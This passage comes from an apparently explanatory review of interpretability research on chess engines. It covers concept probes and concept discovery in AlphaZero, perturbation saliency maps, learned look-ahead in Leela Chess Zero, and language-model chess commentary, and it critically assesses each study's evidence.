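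He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, his colleagues had the copies play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the copy from 64,000 steps was stronger than the one from 32,000 by 365 points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123 points. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that, because if tactics came first, the later gains should have shifted towards the quiet openings, and they did not.

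Some of AlphaZero's preferences may be accidents of training, with no chess reason to give a spectator who asks about them. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of the resulting networks gave a knight move to f6 a probability of about 90 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and preferred to push a pawn to a6. Chess theorists see little difference between the two replies.

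### Why a readable concept may play no part in the choice

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes, like those for Go terms, can't establish a cause. One problem is that a probe may be reading something that merely accompanies the concept. If a king in danger usually had an enemy queen nearby in human games, a probe for king safety could score well by reading the queen's position. Testing it on new positions from the same kind of games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same correlation would be present.

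The network may also contain information that it never uses. Each of AlphaZero's layers adds its output to the previous layer's activations, so information about the board can remain through every layer without affecting the move.

One remedy is to change the concept and see whether the move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is shielding its own king from a rook, for example, moving the queen out of the rook's reach removes the concept "the queen can be captured" but introduces "in check". Researchers can instead leave the board unchanged and alter the activations that the probe reads. This tests more directly whether the network uses those activations, but the altered activations may be unlike any that a real position would produce, and the output may then be meaningless.

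In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) applied the same method to agents they had trained on 4-by-5 and 6-by-6 boards. They probed for four concepts, using half a million positions for each. The 4-by-5 agent learned to represent a material advantage first, then threats to the queen, then mating attacks, which agrees with the early importance of material in AlphaZero's training.

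That agent also drew almost all its games, and a complete search of the game had shown that a draw is the correct result. Yet the probes barely detected whether it was in check, although check severely limits the legal moves. On the 6 by 6 board, the probes could detect material advantage and mate threats before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the larger network and to connections that copy information forward. Because a probe can detect a concept that the network did not learn in training, McGrath and colleagues compare each score with that of an untrained network. A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is missing, since an agent can play well even when a probe barely detects a concept that seems indispensable.

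### Looking for concepts that have no name

Probes can detect only concepts that someone has already defined as a function. To begin looking for others, McGrath and colleagues broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. A few were easy to interpret, such as one that marked where the opponent's pieces could move diagonally, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

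Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then to teach them to grandmasters. They published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), following a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Most of the team had worked on the probing study. They used AlphaGo's move 37 as their model example of knowledge that only a machine had.

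The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing superfluous. They assume that each concept corresponds to a vector $v$ with one weight for every activation in a layer. The weighted sum $v^{\top}z$ then measures how strongly the concept is present when the activations are $z$. A probe uses the same kind of sum, but here the researchers have no true values to fit, so they have to get $v$ from AlphaZero's own choices.

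The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's games where an older version, about 75 Elo points weaker, would have chosen a different move. (A player with a 75-point advantage scores about 61 per cent.) According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blogger's article on the chess site Lichess, they did this to find complex ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and many lines it rejects. Schut and colleagues look for a vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step:

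$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le\tilde{T}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ for those after $t$ moves of a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The lines are $T$ moves long, and the last branch comes five moves before the end, so that every rejected line has several moves to develop. Of the vectors that satisfy the inequalities, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, which usually leaves most weights at zero. The problem is convex, so a standard algorithm can find the best solution.

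Taken literally, a vector made up entirely of zeros satisfies every inequality at no cost. A working version therefore has to rule it out, for instance by requiring the preferred line to win by at least 1. With that requirement, a layer of just three activations is enough to show how the method works:

| Comparison | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 0, −2) |
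| After two moves | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 0) |

On the first comparison alone, the vectors (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5) do equally well, so the concept could be more of the first activation or less of the third. The second comparison decides between them, because only the first activation differs there. The smallest vector that satisfies both comparisons is (1, 0, 0).

A plan may also aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For such plans, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the preferred line must have less of the concept. They discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them could be arbitrary.

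A real layer has thousands of activations, but one position gives only a few comparisons, so many different vectors will satisfy them all. Some of these vectors will reflect chance features of that position. Adding more branches reduces the number of vectors but can't bring it down to one, so much depends on how the researchers filter the results.

### Filters for what is teachable and new

One filter tests whether another agent can learn the concept. The researchers look for more positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separates the preferred line from the rejected ones. They train an agent that lacks the concept on some of the prototypes and see whether it gets better at playing the others. The agent improves faster when the vector is useful and doesn't improve when it is random.

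The other filter selects for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered for each set. AlphaZero's games covered more in the last layer of the main stack and in a layer of the policy output. They searched those two layers and kept a vector only if the directions in AlphaZero's games could account for some part of it that those in human games could not.

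The filter tests what people have played, which is narrower than what they know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but seldom reach a position that calls for it. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The filter is still good at removing vectors that describe ordinary human chess.

The surviving concepts have no names. The researchers drew graphs linking each one to familiar concepts, but they say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to recover, but it is the only way to keep an advantage. Schut and colleagues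 describe the concept, roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

The Lichess article works through another prototype, from the ninth move of a game. Black has knights on d4 and f6 and has not castled. White has a knight on f3 and a pawn on h3, and needs a square for the dark-squared bishop, naturally e3. Black then exchanges knights on f3, moves the other knight to h5 and advances the f-pawn, with a good position.

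AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. This invites Black to attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 after all. White has lost no time, because Black has also spent a move. The only difference from the natural line is that Black's pawn is on h6.

That small difference makes the advance of Black's f-pawn less effective. It also changes a sharp variation in which Black castles, and White exchanges knights on d4 and captures a pawn there with the queen. Black's remaining knight moves from f6 to g4, opening the diagonal for the bishop on g7 to attack the queen. Instead of moving the queen, White takes the knight with the h-pawn. Black's bishop then takes the queen and White recaptures, which leaves White with a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen, normally too little.

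White is nevertheless better if Black's pawn is on h6, whereas Black is much better if it is still on h7. This is probably because White's capture has opened the h-file for a rook, which can take an undefended pawn on h6 and, supported by the bishop on d4, threaten mate on h8.

In the researchers' graph, this concept is strongly linked to recapturing and to White's advantage in space, but a player could not learn from either label to provoke the h-pawn. A chess teacher would probably say "make your opponent weaken the king's position before you put the bishop where you want it". Strong players already know that idea, but it is hard to see that it works here because the reasons lie several moves deep.

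### The test with four grandmasters

The four players were Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in December 2024, after the preprint appeared. First, the players received prototype positions, wrote down their thoughts and chose a move. Then they studied AlphaZero's solutions, each with the main line and a few relevant variations. Finally, they solved new positions based on the same concepts. Each player went through 36 to 48 puzzles in total. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

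All four did better after the teaching. The counts below are those that fit the percentages in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Schut and colleagues concluded from the players' comments that the players understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. They suggest that such strong players had missed the moves because people learn which ideas usually belong to which kind of position, and so may not consider a retreat to c1 when an attack on the king is available. AlphaZero formed its own associations and combines familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules. In the preprint, the researchers add that AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position on the assumption that both sides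 play perfectly, whereas a grandmaster plays against people who make mistakes and may sensibly prefer a move that sets them problems.

### What the gain can and cannot establish

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra correct answers, and player 4 improved by only one puzzle. Without player 1, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, which could easily be luck. If the teaching had no effect and each player was as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would still improve one time in 16. The puzzles used before and after the teaching were also different, and each player had only about a dozen in each set, so a few easier ones in the second set would be enough to produce a gain like player 3's.

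The study had no control group. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, so nobody can tell how much they would have improved from the puzzles alone. Grandmasters have little to gain from general practice at chess problems, which they have done all their lives, but they could well benefit from practice with this particular kind.

The researchers had selected positions that even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero got wrong, so the obvious move was often a mistake. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player might learn to distrust their first idea and look for a quiet move elsewhere on the board. This habit would raise their score on new puzzles of the same type even if they had not understood the separate concepts. Kramnik may have had a head start in learning it because he had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues.

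Testing the players on puzzles from concepts they had not studied could separate the two explanations. If they improved equally on those puzzles, they had learned the style of the positions. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with the machine student, which improved with the prototypes of a real concept but not with those of a random vector. This is good evidence that the prototypes have something learnable in common, but it doesn't show what the four players learned from a handful of them.

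*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the players learned new concepts, for a different reason. People often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something in the variations or can't weigh the idea against others. On this view, the grandmasters missed moves like bishop to g5 because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The position supports this explanation, since the case for the move depends on a queen sacrifice four moves later. But weaker calculation can't by itself explain why the scores rose, because the players did not become better calculators between the phases. Perhaps they learned when a familiar idea was worth calculating. They would then have learned something from AlphaZero, though less than a concept beyond human knowledge.

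Schut and colleagues call the work a "preliminary human study" in the abstract of the 2025 version, and despite its small scale they present it as a proof of concept that people can learn from a superhuman system. The scores are consistent with that, since the players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions of this type, which is a form of task prediction. It is much harder to check whether each player acquired the concept behind a given vector, because nobody can state the concept in words and compare it with what the player believes.

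## Tracing a single chess move to pieces and future moves

The grandmasters studied plans that recur across many positions, but a spectator usually asks about the move just played. Some researchers have tried to answer by marking the pieces that the move depended on, and others by looking inside the network for the later moves that the move sets up.

### Removing a piece and evaluating the position again

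A researcher can make a saliency map of a chess position by perturbation: removing a piece, having the agent evaluate the new position, and colouring the piece according to the change in value. The method needs only the agent's value for each legal move, so it works on programs whose internal workings nobody can inspect.

The difficulty is deciding what to compare. Rahul Iyer and colleagues use the drop in the chosen move's value. Sam Greydanus and colleagues use the squared change in the policy or in the value of the whole position. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a position where these measures give misleading results. White plays a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5. The move works because White's knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen on d1 plays no part in this, but removing it ruins White's position whatever White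 plays, so the older methods mark the queen as important.

Puri and colleagues want a score with two properties. Specificity means that removing the piece hurts the chosen move more than it hurts the others. Relevance means that removing it leaves the other moves' values much the same relative to one another. They first convert the values in position $s$ into shares that add up to 1, and measure how much the share of the chosen move $\hat{a}$ falls in the altered position $s'$:

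$$P(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat{a})-P(s',\hat{a})$$

For relevance, they leave out the chosen move and compute the shares $R$ of the remaining moves. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far these shares shift, and $K$ turns it into a number that is 1 for no shift and approaches 0 for a large one:

$$D=\sum_{a\neq\hat{a}}R(s',a)\ln\frac{R(s',a)}{R(s,a)},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

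The score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the bishop position has 30 legal moves before and after each removal, with invented values in units of a pawn. The agent values bishop b6 at 5 and each of the other 29 moves at 0, so bishop b6 has a share of 0.84. Removing the queen lowers every value by 9. Removing the knight lowers bishop b6 to 0 and changes no other value. Removing Black's pawn on c6 leaves bishop b6 at 5 but raises another move, bishop b4, to 6.

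| Piece removed | Drop in value of bishop b6 | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight, a4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Black pawn, c6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Iyer's measure ranks the queen first, while the new score gives the queen zero and ranks the knight first, as a chess teacher would. The pawn has no part in the trap but still scores 0.36, because removing it makes bishop to b6 the second-best move.

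The result also depends on the units of the agent's values. If they were winning chances between 0 and 1, no move out of 30 could have a share above 9 per cent. $\Delta p$ would then be so small that $S$ would be roughly $2\Delta p$, almost regardless of the relevance term $K$.

Puri and colleagues made most of their chess maps for Stockfish 10 and some for learned agents. They asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and the maps matched the majority's choices better than those from older methods did. This shows that the maps look right to strong players, but it is weaker evidence that they describe what Stockfish computed, since the engine could have found the same move for a reason the experts overlooked.

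### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 also tested the maps by trying to solve 15 puzzles of average difficulty 1800. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map made by one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
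| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did best with the new maps. With either of the older kinds, they did worse than with no map. The paper describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, but its own figures show worse results with them. If every player tried every puzzle and the conditions were equally common, there were about 150 attempts per condition, and chance would seldom produce a gap of 16 points. But answers from the same player, or to the same puzzle, are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 150 independent attempts per condition.

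The larger problem is that the program made each map from the solution. A map that colours the piece to be moved and its supporters is a hint, and a good hint raises the score. The experiment does show that a bad map can do real harm, which matters for anyone considering maps for a broadcast. To find out whether the maps teach anything about chess or the engine, researchers would have to test the same players on new puzzles without maps.

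Puri and colleagues list several limits of their method. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square or an open file mattered. Some removals produce impossible positions, which is why the program never removes a king. Because it removes one piece at a time, it can also miss pieces that matter together. If two knights protect the bishop, for example, removing either one may change nothing, so the program will highlight neither.

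Even with an accurate map, the viewer has to work out what each piece does. In one example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the map marks a rook and a bishop. The rook will give mate on h5 after the king captures the queen, while the bishop guards the escape square g6. A strong player sees this quickly once the two pieces are coloured, but a beginner may not understand why they matter.

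### Why a coloured region is only a hypothesis

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object to inferring an explanation of an agent's behaviour from a saliency map. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Forty claimed to explain what the agent had learned, and only three came with further evidence.

They then tested three such stories on Atari games by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained agents often open a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent is aiming at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it faded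 when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. When the researchers altered the displayed score, the agent earned fewer points, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's brightness hardly changed. The third explanation, that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach, failed because an enemy's brightness had almost no relation to its distance. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

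Part of this criticism applies less to chess. Atari maps come from blurring or masking pixels, which produces screens that the game could never show. Taking a knight off a chessboard usually leaves a position that could occur in a game, so it makes sense to have the program evaluate it. In a related check, Puri and colleagues removed pieces that their own method or the experts had marked as unimportant, and agreement with the experts stayed at 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

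But the main objection still holds, because the map shows only that Stockfish would value bishop b6 less without the knight. To test whether this is because the knight protects the bishop, a researcher could protect the bishop with another piece instead and check whether Stockfish still chooses the move.

### The third move inside Leela

A chess player often chooses a move because of the moves that follow it, which a map of the current pieces shows only indirectly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, uses search to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its policy network also looks ahead when it evaluates a position in a single pass, without search.

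The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can examine what the network stores at h4. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) write in *Chessformer* that earlier chess networks did not naturally allow this kind of analysis. Their newer version of the square-by-square design made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and brought it tournament wins over Stockfish.

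Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line. They dropped every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50 per cent, and where even the small network predicted the opponent's reply. That left 22,500 puzzles. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's turns separately.

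The first test was activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board by adding or removing a pawn or shifting a piece, choosing changes that ruined the solution for Leela but barely affected the small network's choice. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this lowered the correct move's probability, the original activations at that square held information that Leela needed.

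The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square stood out, which is h4 in the example. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of all other moves combined) by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most damaging of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55.

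They also found a route by which this information could reach the first move. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between squares, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that control how much flows between each pair. In one head, L12H12, the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's square was often large. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

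Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. In the example, a "rook head" could pass information about the consequences of a rook on h4 to the squares it would attack. When the researchers blocked this flow of information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from Leela's activations and the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. The patching shows that Leela also uses information stored at the square the probe identifies, whereas the concept probes used on AlphaZero showed only that information was present.

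### Planning or a familiar pattern

These results don't establish how the network finds the third move. A knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate on the h-file is a pattern that experienced players recognize. A network that had stored thousands of such patterns would also need information about h4, so patching h4 would damage its answer in the same way. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise account of the mechanism.

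Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even though anyone calculating the line has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply was usually obvious, or that hiding the best defence from the network doesn't make the first move look any worse.

In 83 per cent of the puzzles they selected, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles. This kind of look-ahead may therefore play little part in quiet positions, or in the choice between bishop d3 and bishop e2.

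Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences in how much individual heads matter. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 is also more active when the line ends in checkmate.

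Cruz extended the analysis to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square had some effect in most types of puzzle. A probe could also decode the seventh move, with accuracy that was low but higher than on an untrained network. L12H12 seems to process moves three to five much as it does moves one to three, which is more consistent with a general procedure than with a store of separate positions.

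Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, a question that Jenner and colleagues had left open. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. When he damaged the third move's square in one line, Leela often favoured the first move of the other line. A player comparing two plans would behave this way, although Cruz says he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

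### Mates that Leela finds and doesn't play

Even if the look-ahead is real, it may not explain the move that Leela plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activations from each layer directly to Leela's policy output to see which move it would play if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranks first at a middle layer, but a different move ranks first in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

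Look-ahead seems to work normally in the puzzles that Leela's policy fails to solve. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The policy chose a wrong move, usually a quiet one, even though Leela's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of cases. Most of the rejected solutions were sacrifices, and nearly half of the puzzles ended in mate.

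Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safety. The last layers favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers pushed the activations in the opposite direction, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

This is good evidence that caution plays a part, but the push had effects beyond forgotten solutions. On a general set of puzzles, Leela with the push also solved about a third of those that no layer had ever solved, and failed 129 that it had got right without the push. Puzzles reward aggression, so making Leela more aggressive would help with many of them whatever had caused the mistakes.

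This finding limits what look-ahead can explain. "Leela saw the mate" may fairly describe the middle layers, but it can't explain a quiet move that misses the mate. In normal play, the search usually corrects the error if it has enough time.

### A missed mate and the pawn on g2

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed single moves through a newer Leela network. They trained simpler components to reproduce what each layer does, using only a small number of active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a rook defends this square". They then switched features off and measured the change in a move's probability.

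In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 supports the capture, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend h7. Leela rates the mating move at 28.8 per cent, below a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8 per cent.

Some of the features match how a player would explain the position. When the researchers strongly suppressed three features that represent the bishop's control from d3 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 0.7 per cent. It fell to 9.3 per cent when they made the network treat h7 as defended by the rook.

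The reason Leela did not give the mate a higher probability was less obvious. Taking White's own pawn off g2 raised the probability to 91.7 per cent, and switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6. Saliency maps are also produced by removing pieces from the board, so a map of Leela's choice could have highlighted g2. But it would not have explained to a spectator what a pawn beside White's king has to do with a mate on h7.

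Lin and colleagues say the pawn leads the network to evaluate the position as secure and the queen as protected, making it less likely to choose immediate action. The evidence for the later steps in this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the pawn matters. Directly altering the feature for queen exchanges raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, out of a gap of more than 60, so most of how the pawn affects the decision remains unexplained.

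The same method can be used to compare moves. The 100 most influential features for each of Leela's top two moves in a position overlap by only about 7 per cent on average. Explaining why Leela chose one move over the other may therefore require describing two largely separate sets of considerations, rather than a single deciding one.

### What a chess player can use

A player can do a rough version of perturbation by deleting a piece in an analysis program and checking whether the engine still recommends the move. The result is easy to understand and accurately describes the engine's behaviour, but the player has to work out the chess reason for it.

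The look-ahead research offers less that is ready to use. Chess programs already display the best line their search has found, so a player can see what is likely to follow knight g6. A display of the network's own look-ahead could add whether the network had already predicted the rook mate before the search began or the search had to find it. In these experiments, however, the researchers took the best lines from the puzzle collection and used them to test the network. They did not give players a readout of Leela's predicted moves.

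The experiments on Leela measured the network's behaviour but did not test whether the findings help people. Lin and colleagues came closest to a human test when they asked three players, rated from about 1000 to above 2100, to judge how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The features from the two kinds of simplified component scored 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, while the network's ordinary neurons scored 2.05. This suggests that people can recognise what many features detect, but the players did not have to use the features to predict a move or solve a position.

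The forgotten puzzles would be a hard test of that kind, because a viewer who has learned that Leela looks ahead will wrongly expect it to play the mate.

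## Programs that put chess moves into words or rules

The experiments on Leela identify pieces and features that affected a move, but a person still has to put the result into words. Some researchers have tried to generate the explanation directly, starting with programs that learn from comments people wrote about their own games. Others have written chess ideas as rules that a computer can apply.

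### Learning from a chess forum

In 2018 Harsh Jhamtani and colleagues released a dataset that pairs about 298,000 chess moves with comments. The moves come from 11,578 games on GameKnot, a site whose members annotate their games move by move. The researchers sorted the comments into categories, including descriptions of the move, judgments of its quality and comparisons with alternatives. They trained a neural network to write similar comments one word at a time, using the move and features such as threats and scores from a separate chess engine.

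Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, thought that a program that comments on chess should also be able to play it. They trained an engine on 36 million moves from games between fairly strong players, and on games it played against itself. They connected the engine to a text generator and trained the two together. The generator receives the engine's preferred move as well as the one played, so that it can compare them. When it comments on a plan, it receives a few further moves that the engine played against itself.

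Both teams scored their programs with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated comment shares with the human one. This is a poor test for chess, since two good comments on the same move may share few words. Zang and colleagues therefore also paid ten chess players to rate 150 sets of comments from 1 to 5.

| Source of the comment | Accuracy | Insight | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.84 |
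| Fixed templates | 4.03 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
| Zang and colleagues | 3.91 | 3.51 | 3.61 |

Jhamtani's program could write three kinds of comment. On these, it scored 3.32 for accuracy, and the newer program scored 3.99. The templates, which fill the move into a ready-made sentence, were the most accurate of all, because only reporting a move, such as a knight moving to e2, leaves little room for error.

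Forum members played these moves, and the comments give the players' reasons or a reader's guess at them. A program that learns from such comments therefore produces rationalisations, even when the chess analysis in them is good. The model that Upol Ehsan and colleagues trained on people's explanations also produces rationalisations.

### Giving the writer an engine's verdict

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, used separate programs to judge moves and to write about them. They collected 373,919 commented moves from the same forum and trained small models to extract tags from each comment, such as "mistake" or a suggested alternative. A language model, a program trained to produce text, then learned to write comments that fit the tags. The tags for new moves come from Leela. For example, if a move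 gives a much lower chance of winning than Leela's choice, the language model receives the tag "blunder".

Raters preferred these comments to those from Jhamtani's program in 72 to 75 per cent of samples. They preferred them in only 54 to 59 per cent when the alternative came from a version of the same program that was given the board but no tags. With 100 samples for each kind of comment, that is too close to an even split to show how much Leela contributed. The tags also determine only part of the sentence. In one example, the program correctly praised a move but gave a false reason for it.

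Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger writer, and tried to supply some of the reasons as well. They trained a classifier on Leela's activations for each of 21 concepts from Stockfish 8, much as in the probing of AlphaZero. Each classifier gives a concept vector $v_c$. If $z$ stands for Leela's activations, a move changes the concept's score by

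$$\Delta_c=v_c^{\top}\left(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The prompt to GPT-4o contains the concepts that the move changes most, the engine's evaluation, and a list of every attack on an opponent's piece. The classifiers were right 91 per cent of the time on average, but Kim and colleagues trained and tested them on positions that scored in the top or bottom 5 per cent for each concept. Detecting the small change that a single move makes is probably harder.

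Five players with an average rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves from the forum games. Scores in the first two columns below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows how often the players found references to illegal moves or to pieces that weren't there.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Illegal moves or missing pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 0.62 | 0.30 | not reported |
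| Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.15 | not reported |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The full system's comments are about as correct as the forum members' and cover much more. Jhamtani's program is just as correct, but its comments average nine words. Kim and colleagues added the list of attacks to prevent board errors, so it may account for some of the last drop in them. Errors about long-term advantages stayed at 0.28 with or without help.

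### A bishop check, step by step

In an endgame that Kim and colleagues use as an example, Black has a bishop, a knight and four pawns against White's knight and six pawns. Black moves the bishop from b4 to d2, checking the white king on f4. The table shows the move at each step of such a system. The evaluation, the line and the comment come from the example, but the concept changes are invented.

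| Step | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Black is ahead by 2.32 pawns | Engine |
| Best line | Bishop d2 is the best move, and White's king should go to g3; knight c5 is about as good | Engine |
| Concepts | White's king safety −0.9, Black's bishop +0.4 | Classifiers reading Leela's activations |
| Attacks | The bishop on d2 attacks the king on f4 | Program that applies the rules of chess |
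| Comment | A good move that forces the king to move, "gaining tempo and improving the position of the Black bishop" | Language model |

The praise repeats the engine's evaluation. The king does have to move, because White can neither capture the bishop nor block the check, and g3 is the only safe square. The language model adds the claim that the bishop now stands better. The concept score could have prompted this, but the program never calculated what the bishop does on d2.

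Other comments would be equally true, for example that the check drives White's king back towards the edge, or that the bishop protects Black's pawn on h6 once the king has gone. The procedure doesn't show which of these facts, if any, made the engine rate the move highly. The comment also can't answer the contrastive question "why the check and not knight c5?" The engine rates knight c5, which attacks a pawn on d3, about as highly as the check, so the accurate answer may be that it hardly distinguishes between them.

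Kim and colleagues hope that language can connect an engine's internal reasoning with the user. The concept scores come from inside a network, an advantage over the earlier systems. But they measure what the move changes, so a terrible check may lower the king-safety score as much as a good one. To show that king safety influenced the choice, researchers would have to alter the network's activations, as Lin and colleagues did.

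The human evaluation could not have shown whether comments were faithful to an engine's decisions, because forum members had chosen the moves. Raters saw a move and a comment, and judged whether the comment was correct, relevant, complete, clear and fluent. No one tested whether readers could predict the engine's next move afterwards. Kim and colleagues mention a related gap, which is that their raters were experienced players, although commentary is often meant for beginners.

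### Counting false claims

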